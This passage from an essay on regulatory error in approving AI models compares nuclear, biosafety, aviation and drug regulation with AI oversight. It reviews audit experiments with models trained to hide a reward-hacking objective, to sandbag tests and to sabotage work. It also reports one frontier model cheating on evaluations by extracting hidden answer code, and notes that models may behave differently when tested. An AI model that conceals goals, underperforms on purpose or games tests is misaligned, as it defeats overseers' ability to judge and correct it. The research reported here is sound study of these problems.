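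The recent record is clearer. The NRC licensed more than a dozen new reactors in the 2010s, but companies completed only two. In South Carolina, the owners abandoned two partly built reactors in 2017 after costs soared and the main contractor went bankrupt. None of these projects failed because it lacked a licence, although licence conditions may have made them more expensive.

One radiation rule is better evidence of overcaution. US law limits radiation doses to 5 rem a year for nuclear workers and 0.1 rem a year for members of the public. For about 50 years, the NRC has also required companies to keep doses below those limits and "as low as reasonably achievable", a standard known as ALARA. In WXXI News' *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026), the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, compares it to telling drivers that the limit is 55 miles per hour but that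 they must also drive as slowly as reasonably achievable. In the same article, Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist, calls the idea fair but says that in practice it forced companies to take ever stricter precautions.

ALARA shows how vague wording can slow an industry down, which was the hope for AI expressed in the 2022 reply. A company that meets a numerical limit has nothing more to do, but under ALARA an inspector can always ask whether a little more shielding would have been reasonable. National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules* (2026) reports that the NRC now says the rule led to subjective enforcement and to spending that did little for safety. This admission is weaker evidence because the NRC made it after a presidential order to reconsider the rule. The industry had complained about the cost for years, according to The Daily Record's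 *US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation* (2026). Neither the NRC's admission nor the industry's complaints show how many reactors the rule prevented.

In July 2026 the NRC proposed dropping ALARA. The ordinary dose limits would stay the same, though some workers could receive more in special circumstances. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, objected that companies would lose their incentive to keep doses well below the limits. McDermott (2026) reports in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* that Nieh expects few changes at existing plants but thinks clearer requirements would help companies design smaller reactors.

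The order also told the NRC to reconsider its scientific model, in which every dose of radiation carries some risk of cancer and the risk rises in proportion to the dose. The NRC kept the model because it decided that the evidence does not support a threshold below which radiation is safe, according to Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026). It proposed to become less strict even though its view of the danger had not changed, which shows that a regulator's strictness can change independently of its knowledge.

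Other parts of the reform may affect how well the NRC can tell safe reactors from dangerous ones. Trump ordered it to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to cut staff. In October 2026 it finalised a rule that lets companies reuse test results from military and Energy Department reactor projects. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* quotes NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell telling Congress that the agency had lost "the very senior, most experienced folks". A rule published in November sets strict completion dates for contested licensing hearings, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). Later that month the NRC issued a rule that would stop it from automatically sending licence renewals to its committee of outside safety experts. That rule takes effect in February 2027 unless it draws significant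 objections, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026).

The NRC says it will still review every application independently. But if drug regulation is any guide, an agency with firm deadlines and fewer experts is more likely to approve something it should not. The reform also shows that a regulator's caution can be fragile, whereas the 2022 reply described a bureaucracy that might hold AI back indefinitely. ALARA had lasted half a century when a president who wanted more electricity, partly for AI data centres, began dismantling it with a single order.

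### Risky research

Ethics boards offer a way around the selection problem, because researchers who work at several sites often have to submit the same study to several boards. In 2006, Lee Green and colleagues described seeking approval for an observational study at 43 clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The study posed so little risk that it qualified for a quick, simplified review. Ten sites gave it that review, 31 required a full review, one exempted the study from review, and one rejected it as too risky. Staff spent about 4,680 hours on the approvals over 19 months.

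The right answer was known in this case, and 32 of the 43 sites were stricter than necessary, while only one was too lenient. This is some of the most direct evidence for the reply's view that reviewers are cautious. But the study carried almost no risk, so boards had little chance to be too lenient. Testing whether they also miss real dangers would require sending them a study with a serious hidden flaw.

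A closer parallel to a ban on AI research is the US government's treatment of experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Scientists do these experiments partly to learn which natural strains might cause a pandemic, and critics fear that an altered virus could escape. In October 2014 the government paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more easily spread among mammals through the air. It also asked scientists who already had grants for such experiments to stop them voluntarily. Routine testing of natural strains could continue unless scientists expected it to have those effects, and an agency could exempt work it considered urgently necessary for public health or national security.

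The pause initially affected 21 projects funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. The NIH later let about half of them resume. Some of these were developing laboratory animals that could catch MERS, because scientists needed such animals to test treatments and vaccines. The pause had evidently halted some work that officials did not want to stop. In December 2017 the government replaced the pause with case-by-case review, which covered only a handful of projects over the next few years.

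The episode partly supports both sides of the 2022 argument. Officials blocked a whole category of research before any disaster had happened, and without first working out which projects were dangerous. But the category was narrow, exemptions came within months, and the pause ended after three years. Scientists with private funding could have continued throughout.

In May 2025 Trump signed an order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until the government had written a new policy. The order's definition covers research on any infectious agent or toxin, whereas the earlier pause named three kinds of virus. To meet the definition, the research must be work that could have significant consequences for society and that seeks or achieves one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent resistant to treatment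 or changing which species it can infect.

Applying this definition takes a lot of judgment. Bacteria can become resistant to a drug during ordinary research on how that drug works, and someone must then decide whether the consequences could be significant. The NIH asked grant holders to identify projects that might qualify. By July 2025 it had flagged more than 40, according to press reports, including some on tuberculosis, which had not been part of the earlier debate over altered flu viruses. The wider definition caught more projects, which is consistent with the reply's argument, but that alone does not show how many were safe.

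Both measures worked through grants, which gave the government an unusually simple way to stop research. Private investors pay for most frontier AI development, so officials would need other legal powers to halt it. The pathogen cases do show that governments are willing to suspend research over a harm that has not yet happened, which the commenter quoted earlier doubted.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

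Aircraft regulators have as much reason as anyone to fear visible victims, but the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017 with a flaw that contributed to two crashes. The crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

The flaw was in the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. It relied on a single sensor, although the aircraft carried two. If that sensor failed, the software could push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots struggled to raise it. During development, Boeing raised the limit on how far the software could move the tail's horizontal stabiliser at one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to know did not learn of this change, and the pilots' manual did not explain the software.

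The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, as US law allowed. They checked the design on the agency's behalf while Boeing paid their salaries, so they were much like a compliance department with a regulator's authority. Delegation is useful because the people closest to a design understand it best, but it also relies on the company to tell the regulator what it knows. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

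Poor information explains why the FAA originally approved the 737 MAX, but it does not fully explain why the agency let the aircraft keep flying after the first crash. An internal FAA analysis after that crash estimated that, without a fix, the aircraft might have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet. The agency reminded pilots how to respond to such a failure while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded the aircraft only after the second crash, when most other countries had already done so.

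By then many 737 MAX aircraft were in service, and grounding them would have disrupted airlines and embarrassed both Boeing and the FAA. Officials took the passive course and left the approval in place, as the theory of career worries would predict.

### Whether drug-style approval could work for AI

The 2022 reply favored copying the FDA, whose power depends on conditions that took a long time to develop. Carpenter and Ezell count a regulator's power to say no as approval regulation only if the regulator also requires the company to run tests and uses the results to decide whether it may proceed. The regulator usually demands more evidence than the company would have wanted for itself, so the company tests more thoroughly. A drug company also hopes to win approval for future products, which gives it a reason to be honest about the current one. Counting wrong decisions would therefore miss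 much of the benefit and most of the cost, which come before the regulator decides anything.

This is possible for drugs partly because a molecule is a definite product, and the FDA usually knows who is developing it and when they are testing it. Researchers also know many of the ways a drug can go wrong, such as liver damage, and can measure how often each happens in large groups of patients. Insurers and doctors help keep unapproved drugs out of ordinary medical use.

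Frontier AI meets some of these conditions. Training the largest models takes so much computing power that the companies supplying it may notice, and the cost may keep the number of developers small enough to watch. But later users can modify a model, and cheaper training methods could bring in many smaller developers. A model can also do harm before anyone applies to release it, for example if someone steals it, while a rejected drug on a shelf poses little such danger. A regulator might therefore have to approve the training of a model as well as its release.

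Carpenter and Ezell consider enforcement one of the two most serious obstacles. It is incomplete even for drugs. They cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had completed only 26 of 85 promised follow-up studies. Banking regulators in the United States rely on more than 60,000 examiners, even though banks are among the most closely documented companies in the world. Nobody has the access to AI developers that these examiners have to banks, and many developers are reluctant to share information about their models.

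The other obstacle is that AI has no equivalent of a large trial for a well-understood side effect. Testers try to provoke a model into dangerous behaviour, but they tend to test for dangers they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests that US regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Advanced models might also learn to behave well during a test and differently afterwards. But Carpenter and Ezell also warn against choosing the most restrictive response simply because someone can imagine the end of the world. The reviewer would then be deciding how strict to be without estimating how likely the danger is.

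They leave open the possibility that approval regulation could work for AI. A 1906 US law let officials remove bad drugs from the market but not stop most new ones from reaching it. Review before sale began in the 1930s, after advances in drug science and a series of crises, and companies did not have to prove that their drugs worked until 1962. Europe started with looser rules and moved towards the American model, contrary to the common fear that countries will compete to have the weakest regulation. Regulators might likewise learn what to measure in AI from lighter rules, such as reporting requirements, before they gain the power to block it.

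Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge a weakness in this gradual approach. Drug regulators could learn from disasters because each one harmed a limited number of people and left the agency able to change its rules. If the worst predictions about AI are right, the first major failure might leave regulators no chance to learn from it.

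## Experiments on telling a dangerous model from a safe one

Researchers can directly measure how well examiners tell dangerous models from safe ones by planting a fault in a model and asking someone else to find it. The examiners are mostly AI safety specialists with good tools, or AI agents that such specialists built. Compliance staff may know more about how their colleagues made a model, but apart from that advantage they are unlikely to do better than these examiners.

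### Finding a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in a scoring system instead of doing the task properly (reward hacking), and to conceal this objective. Four teams then examined the model without knowing its objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four found it.

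The teams had an easier job in one respect than a real reviewer, who has to decide whether anything is wrong with a model. The teams already knew that something was wrong and only had to work out what. The experiment also included no safe model, so it can't show how often they would have raised a false alarm.

Experiments like this are hard to repeat because expert auditors are scarce and can't be tested again on a puzzle they have already solved, so researchers have started using AI agents as auditors. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, describes an agent that found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Both figures may be too high, because Anthropic had also used this puzzle while building the agent.

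Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test, with 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. These range from mild ones, such as flattering the user, to more worrying ones, such as secretly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An attempt counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts using chat alone, and in 58% with the most useful extra tool, which had a second AI write many varied texts for the tested model to continue.

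The results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. The agent succeeded in 51% of attempts on the easiest group of models and 22% on the hardest, averaged across tools. Nobody knows which group is more like a future model whose fault arose by accident. The main results include no false-alarm rate because all 56 models have a hidden behaviour, so an examiner who suspected every model would always have been right.

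The benchmark may mislabel some of its models. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports checking 13 AuditBench models against criteria fixed in advance. To pass, a model had to show its documented behaviour in more than half of the situations meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the ordinary model Qwen3-14B did. Only seven passed. The check appears to have covered the benchmark's smaller models, since it used Qwen3-14B for comparison, while the success rates above come from larger ones. Still, if a model rarely shows a behaviour, an examiner's failure to find it hardly counts as a false clearance.

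### Audits with safe models among the suspects

The experiment in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included safe models. It was run mostly by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. A model sandbags when it does worse on a test than it could, which might lead examiners to underestimate what it can do. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged on some tests. The other three were harmless, although two of them had odd habits, such as switching languages, that might make an examiner suspicious. A second team of three or four people then had a combined 160 working hours to find the sandbaggers.

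The examiners judged one of the five models correctly. They flagged all three harmless models and one sandbagger, and concluded that "the only model that should be deployed" was the other sandbagger. They then received another 80 hours and permission to train the models further, to see whether a few correct examples would bring out hidden ability. This exposed the sandbagger they had cleared and made them less suspicious of one harmless model, but it also made them less sure about the sandbagger they had caught, so they ended with two of the five judged correctly.

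In the terms used earlier, these examiners had little sorting ability and were strict. This seems to be only limited support for the 2022 reply, because they were looking for sandbaggers in a game that contained some, and flagging a model had no consequences for them outside the game. Someone whose employer wants to release a model has quite different incentives.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result. The team trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and added two versions without that training. An AI agent tested each model in about 2,100 conversations. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then read the agent's reports and some of the conversations, and identified all five correctly within two hours.

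The agent's overall reports and scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. Clear evidence against the other two was hard to spot among thousands of conversations in which all five models behaved somewhat erratically, and the researcher had to find it by reading the conversations with the most alarming scores. A compliance department that looked only at the overall reports and scores would have cleared two saboteurs.

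Each experiment involved only five models. Someone who tossed a coin for each model would get all five right about once in 32 tries, so luck is an unlikely explanation for the success at Anthropic. They would do as badly as the sandbagging examiners did on their first attempt about once in five tries, so that failure is consistent with guessing.

The two experiments differ most in concealment. Treutlein and colleagues did not train their sabotaging models to hide, and they caution that a model whose sabotage looked like honest mistakes would be much harder to catch. The sandbagging team, by contrast, designed its models to fool the examiners. Accidental faults may be easier to find than deliberately hidden ones, but the results give little reason to think that reviewers would recognise a model that was hiding something.

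Developers may not always need to recognise a sandbagging model. Taylor and colleagues found that training a model on a single correct example from a test brought out the full ability of both sandbagging models. The same training sometimes improved harmless models too, so it was an unreliable way to tell them apart. Taylor and colleagues still recommend that developers use it to remove possible sandbagging, which would make test results more trustworthy even if nobody knew which models had been sandbagging.

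### What examiners gain from more access

Some developers let customers train a model further on their own data, and a malicious customer can use this to remove the model's safeguards. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) tested whether an AI agent could recognise such models. The agent audited eight harmful models and five harmless ones 20 times each, and gave each model a risk score. A model counted as harmful if its score reached a chosen threshold. The table gives the share of audits of harmful models in which the agent caught the problem, at two thresholds.

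| What the agent could do | Caught, with 1% false alarms | Caught, with 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Question the model before and after the customer's training | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Run a standard safety test | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Read the training data | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Question the models and read the data | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Use the full set of tools, including tests adapted to the suspected attack | 56.2% | 60.1% |

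Questioning alone was nearly useless because many of these models behave normally unless someone uses them as the attacker intended. The agent found clues in the training data about what to look for. At the strictest limit on false alarms, the agent with all its tools caught 56% of harmful models, compared with 42% for the hypothetical skilled reviewer described earlier. If both may flag 5% of safe models, the reviewer catches about 68% and the agent 60%.

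The 56% figure depends on allowing one false alarm in the 100 audits of harmless models. If Egler and colleagues had allowed none, the agent with all its tools would have caught only 6.2%. Giving the agent more tools made it more suspicious of some harmless models as well as harmful ones.

The evidence on access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, is more mixed. Anthropic found that tools for examining the model's internal workings, together with a search of its training data, were key to finding the hidden objective in the puzzle by Marks and colleagues. In AuditBench, tools for examining internal workings raised the agent's success from about 40% to 47% on the easiest models, made little difference on another group, and slightly lowered success on models trained more strongly not to confess. The examiners in the sandbagging experiment had a tool that looked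 for signs of deception inside the models. Relying on it would have improved their judgements somewhat, but it gave false alarms and they did not trust it enough.

If these results hold for real models, a regulator who can only question a finished model is at a serious disadvantage to the company's staff, who can read the training data and retrain the model. A legal right to see that data might improve a regulator's judgement more than further questioning would.

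### A laboratory trial that left the answer open

Capability evaluations test whether a model can do something dangerous, so they don't require guessing at its hidden aims. But a model's test score may not show how much it would help a person do harm. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this help directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use the internet either with leading AI models (77 people) or without AI (76 people). The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests.

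Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no technical instruction. On average they attended 37 of the 39 four-hour sessions, more than 22,000 hours of work in total, and few regulators could run such a trial for every new model.

The main outcome was completing the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people succeeded in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

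Other results suggested some benefit. In the cell culture task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, though the gap could be due to chance. People with AI also tended to get further through the procedures even when they did not finish. A statistical model that combined the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could therefore range from a modest hindrance to a large benefit.

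Suppose a regulator counts a model as dangerous if it more than doubles a novice's chance of completing such a task. The models in the trial have about a 13% chance of meeting that definition, assuming the uncertainty in the estimate follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which fits the published interval well. A regulator with the 1% threshold from the earlier example would restrict them, while one with a 50% threshold would permit them. The trial narrows the range of possible effects, but the decision still depends mostly on how strict the regulator is.

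The trial also does not establish the worst case. It tested novices, and people with training might make better use of the same advice. The models dated from mid-2025 and were no longer the newest when the results appeared in February 2026. But the models had done very well on written biology tests, in some cases better than experts, and the trial found much less practical benefit than those scores might suggest. A reviewer who relied on the written tests could have overestimated the danger.

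### A result that depended on how testers counted cheating

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model can complete half the time. Length here means how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026 METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same way.

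METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Excluding attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, but this removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, and the 95% interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. The lowest figure is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, and the highest is nearly seven working weeks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

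If a regulation restricted models with a time horizon of more than 40 hours, the choice of scoring rule would determine whether it covered GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither of the simple rules is obviously right. Extracting an answer does not show that a model can carry out a long software project, but someone worried about network attacks might consider the ability to find hidden code more relevant than the task itself.

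METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, but it still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and was not far ahead of its rivals. It based this on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI progress. The conclusion may well be right, but a regulator would find it harder to defend in a dispute than a test result, because it rests on expert judgement and information supplied by the developer. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but it advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

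Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. METR found the visible cheating partly reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious misconduct. It said it might worry more about a future model with far fewer visible faults, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. A clean record could therefore mean that a model behaves well or that it hides its misconduct, and METR says testers cannot tell which without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

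### Are benchmarks a false promise?

In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) argue that regulators should not rely on standardised tests, known as benchmarks, to decide whether a model is safe. They compare benchmarks with crash tests. If a car protects its passengers in a crash at 100 kilometres an hour, engineers can expect it to do so at lower speeds, because they understand the physics. Nobody understands language models well enough to make a similar prediction. A model that passes a test might fail when a user asks for the same thing in slightly different words, and approving it would give the public false confidence.

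In one experiment, researchers took 160 requests for dangerous or illegal help from an existing benchmark and put each one to 11 models in 20 versions. The versions differed only in formatting and in the wording of the instructions around the request. For most models, the safety score varied by at least 5% between versions, and for one model it varied by 20%. Sometimes changing lower case to upper case turned a refusal into an answer.

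This shows that the score depends partly on wording, which is a good reason to test several versions of each request. The score can still be informative, because a variation of 5% will not hide the difference between a model that refuses about 95% of dangerous requests and one that refuses about 50%. Some of the variation could also be chance, since typically only about a quarter of the pairs of versions that Stanovsky and colleagues compared differed significantly. The 11 models were fairly small and had public weights, so frontier models might do better or worse.

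The argument is strongest for deliberate misuse, because an attacker can keep trying. If a model refuses a request 95% of the time, and each rewording is an independent attempt, the chance that it refuses 20 rewordings in a row is only 36%. Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure would probably be higher, but a model with a good average score can still have a serious weakness.

But the crash-test comparison sets too high a standard. Doctors often do not fully understand how a drug works, yet regulators still learn a lot from trials because the patients in them resemble those who will take the drug later. Benchmarks could be useful in the same way if the test requests resembled what people ask after release. That can be tested, but Stanovsky and colleagues do not test it, because they compare one test wording with another rather than test scores with harm in use.

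Their prediction that benchmarks will lead regulators to approve unsafe systems also leaves out the opposite error, rejecting safe ones. An unlucky wording can make a model look worse than it usually is, and the biology trial suggests that written tests may exaggerate how much a model helps a novice.

They would have regulators classify uses of AI rather than test models. High-risk uses, such as medical diagnosis, would require human oversight and audits of what the system does in practice, while lower-risk uses would need only warnings and information for users. This is sensible for a hospital, which can employ someone to check each diagnosis and keep records of the mistakes. It does much less to stop a person who uses a general-purpose chatbot to plan an attack, because that person will not register the use as high-risk or arrange for oversight.

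## Studies of written rules that sort AI systems by risk

Few compliance officers examine a model the way those auditors did. Most read a description of a system, find the category in a law or company policy that seems to fit, and apply the duties that go with it. Whoever wrote the rules has already judged how dangerous each category is. A reviewer with no intuition about AI could therefore make good decisions, provided that the more dangerous systems fall into the higher-risk categories and that different reviewers would put the same system in the same category.

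The EU's AI Act is the most ambitious set of such categories. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring. It allows "high-risk" systems, but their providers must manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. Providers of chatbots and some other systems only have to tell people that they are dealing with AI, and almost all other systems carry no duties. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety check under any of 20 other EU laws, such as those on machinery or medical devices. It can also be high-risk because people use it in a listed field such as hiring, education or law enforcement.

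*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that a system's risk class depends on its field of use and not on how it works. A hiring program that treats applicants fairly is in the same class as one that marks down women. According to *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026), EU lawmakers judged the risks in the abstract and in advance, leaving companies to classify their own systems. Even a correct classification can therefore raise a false alarm, because safe hiring programs carry the same compliance costs as dangerous ones. The appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* cites research for the European Commission that put those costs at €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year for a firm with 50 employees and one product.

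### Systems that fit no class

In *AI Act* (2023), the German initiative appliedAI, which promotes AI in industry, reviewed 106 AI systems under drafts of the EU law. The systems covered ten business functions, including marketing and legal work. The reviewers classified 19 systems (18%) as high-risk and 44 (42%) as low-risk, thought one might be illegal, and could not classify the other 42 (40%). The share of high-risk systems could therefore be between 18% and 58%, whereas the European Commission had expected 5% to 15%.

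Nine of the ten systems for human resources were high-risk, and 13 of the 14 for marketing and sales were low-risk. In accounting and finance, seven of ten were unclear. Many of the doubts were about law and had little to do with AI. An engineer who understood the system perfectly could not have said, for example, whether an AI is still a safety component if the machine has a backup that prevents harm when the AI fails, or whether a company that is legally required to look for money laundering is acting on behalf of the police.

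appliedAI assumed that companies would put doubtful systems in the high-risk class to be safe. In its discussions with European institutions, however, most of the unclear cases seemed to belong in the lower class. If so, reviewers with the same text and the same systems lean in opposite directions, which fits the theory that they avoid whichever mistake they would be blamed for. A company that guesses too low risks a fine, while officials might be embarrassed if more than half of all business AI turned out to be high-risk. The evidence is thin, since it consists of an assumption about companies and some conversations with officials.

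The related appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* had grown to 641 systems by September 2024. The institute cautions that its early entries ignore an exemption in the final law. The exemption lets a provider treat a system in a listed field as not high-risk if, for instance, the system only performs a narrow procedural task and does not profile people. The provider decides whether the exemption applies, so companies partly judge the danger of their own systems.

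For its later study of German start-ups, the appliedAI Institute had a language model classify 2,451 uses of AI at 628 companies from public descriptions, and lawyers then reviewed the results. They could not classify 69 of the start-ups (11%). Of the other 559, 25% had at least one high-risk use, 26% had only transparency duties and 48% were low-risk.

The Commission's estimate that 5% to 15% of AI applications are high-risk may still be right, although the institute concluded that it does not hold for German start-ups. The Commission was estimating the share of applications, while the study counts each start-up by its riskiest use. With about four uses per start-up, a quarter of start-ups would have at least one high-risk use if 7% of all uses were high-risk and these were spread at random. The true share is probably higher than 7%, because start-ups often make several products for the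 same field. The two studies also looked at different kinds of systems and counted them differently, so the drop from 40% unclear to 11% does not show that the law became clearer.

The Commission published draft guidance on the high-risk class on 19 May 2026, more than three months after the Act's deadline. On 7 May, EU negotiators had agreed to postpone the high-risk duties, and the change became law in July. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 in the listed fields and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. All these counts are therefore forecasts of how companies will apply rules they do not yet have to follow.

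### Whether reviewers agree with one another

Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, studied what happens when employees classify their own systems. They turned the EU AI Act into an online questionnaire and gave it to 78 people at a company with more than 100,000 employees. Eleven used it under observation and 67 alone. People struggled with the terms "AI system" and "safety component", the second of which other EU laws define differently. The Commission tried to clarify "AI system" in 2025, but its guidelines exclude systems with "limited capacity" to analyse patterns and do not define "limited".

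When the questionnaire asked about banned practices, several of the observed employees considered how somebody might misuse their system, although the question was about its intended use. Considering misuse is useful when looking for danger, but here it often led them to the wrong legal class, presumably one that was too strict. Of the 67 employees who worked alone, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. Schnitzer and colleagues studied these difficulties rather than accuracy, so their study does not show how often employees chose the right class.

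People with legal training disagree too. In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025) gave six of them 120 excerpts from technical documents that a language model had written about fictional high-risk systems. Three people read each excerpt and scored from 1 to 5 how likely the system was to comply with a particular article of the Act. Their agreement was 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. For one credit-scoring system, the three scores were 1, 5 and 5.

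Much of the disagreement came from two of the six people. One tended to score about 0.9 points too low and the other 0.6 points too high, and agreement rises to 0.79 without them. All six had attended the same training session and were applying the same law, so they differed largely in how strict they were.

Marino and colleagues also gave the task to ten language models. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within a point of the experts' median score on 113 of the 120 excerpts. OpenAI's o3-mini ranked the excerpts in much the same order as the experts but was more lenient, scoring 54% of them as more compliant than the experts did and only 2% as less compliant. When the researchers told GPT-4o to be harsh, it became less lenient but also agreed less with the experts. Newer models may do better.

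Sorting systems into the EU's risk classes may be easier when the description is complete. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) reports a test in which a language model sorted generated scenarios. The model identified 88% of the high-risk scenarios, and 82% of those it labelled high-risk were in fact high-risk.

Real descriptions of AI uses often leave out the fact that determines their risk category. For *ExploreGen* (2024), three compliance experts rated each AI use on a list. The software had labelled one use, identifying suspects in video footage for the police, as high-risk, but two of the experts thought the EU should ban it. The EU AI Act bans most live identification in public places and treats identification from recordings as high-risk, so the category depends on whether the footage is live. Language models could help reviewers notice such gaps. *ContextLens* (2026) reports that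 models and two graduate students with legal training agreed closely on which facts were missing from a case.

Agreement also depends on what people have to decide when they apply a rule. In *Mapping the Authorized Boundary* (2026), two people applied Australian universities' rules on generative AI to 75 cases. They agreed about disclosure in 88% of cases but chose the same overall verdict, from five options, in only 57%. Most disputes were about whether a rule clearly prohibited something or clearly allowed it.

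### Counting calculations

The EU's risk classes are based on use, so they are a poor fit for a general-purpose model, which could help someone write a letter or build a weapon. For these models, EU lawmakers set a compute threshold, which leaves less room for argument. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the developer must then test it, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California's 2025 law on frontier models uses a threshold of 10^26 operations and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Exceeding either threshold does not by itself block a model.

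A common estimate of the total number of operations needed to train a model is six times the number of weights in the model times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data. A model with 400 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold and below California's. A compliance officer can calculate this before training starts, without knowing what the model will be able to do. At 400 trillion useful operations a second per chip, 10,000 chips need about a month to reach 10^25 operations, so suppliers may well notice a training run of that size.

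These thresholds use calculation as a stand-in for ability, but developers keep finding ways to get more ability from less calculation. If better methods cut the calculation needed for a given ability by two thirds every year, an ability that takes 2 × 10^26 operations today would fall below California's threshold after one year and the EU's after three.

Two equally capable models can fall on opposite sides of a training-computation threshold because one developer used old, wasteful methods and the other used new, efficient ones. The efficient model is a false clearance if that level of ability is dangerous, and the wasteful model is a false alarm if it is harmless. Developers can also make a small model more capable by letting it calculate for longer while it answers, which adds nothing to the training total.

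Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other, but the EU's AI Act also allows exceptions. The Commission can classify a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model does not pose one. Both exceptions may correct errors, but they require someone to judge how dangerous the model is.

### A test with two limits

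China tests how a model responds to questions. Its standards committee set out a security test for public generative AI services in February 2024. The provider compiles at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, then tests the model on at least 300 of each. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. A national standard that took effect in November 2025 keeps the same limits.

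A model fails the second limit if it refuses every question and the first if it answers every question. If it refuses at random, it fails at least one limit, however often it refuses. Even the skilled reviewer from the earlier example could not meet both limits. A model also cannot pass by refusing every question on a sensitive topic, because the permitted questions must cover subjects such as China's political system and history.

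But "forbidden" includes content that threatens state power or socialist values, so a good score partly measures compliance with censorship. The sample is also small enough that a model that refuses only 93% of forbidden questions would still pass a test of 300 of them about one time in ten, and a provider that runs the test itself could try again. If one in 1,000 questions from the public is forbidden, about 98% of the questions refused by a model that just meets both limits will be permitted ones.

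The two limits apply to the model's errors in judging questions, not to officials' errors in judging models. Regulators could test their reviewers the same way, with a mix of safe and dangerous models, but they would need to know already which models were which.

### Bans defined by their outcome

Some campaigners want to ban any AI that could lead to human extinction. In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, Hernandez objects that such a ban cannot work in advance, because nobody can prove an offence defined by its outcome until that outcome has happened, and by then nobody would be left to enforce the law.

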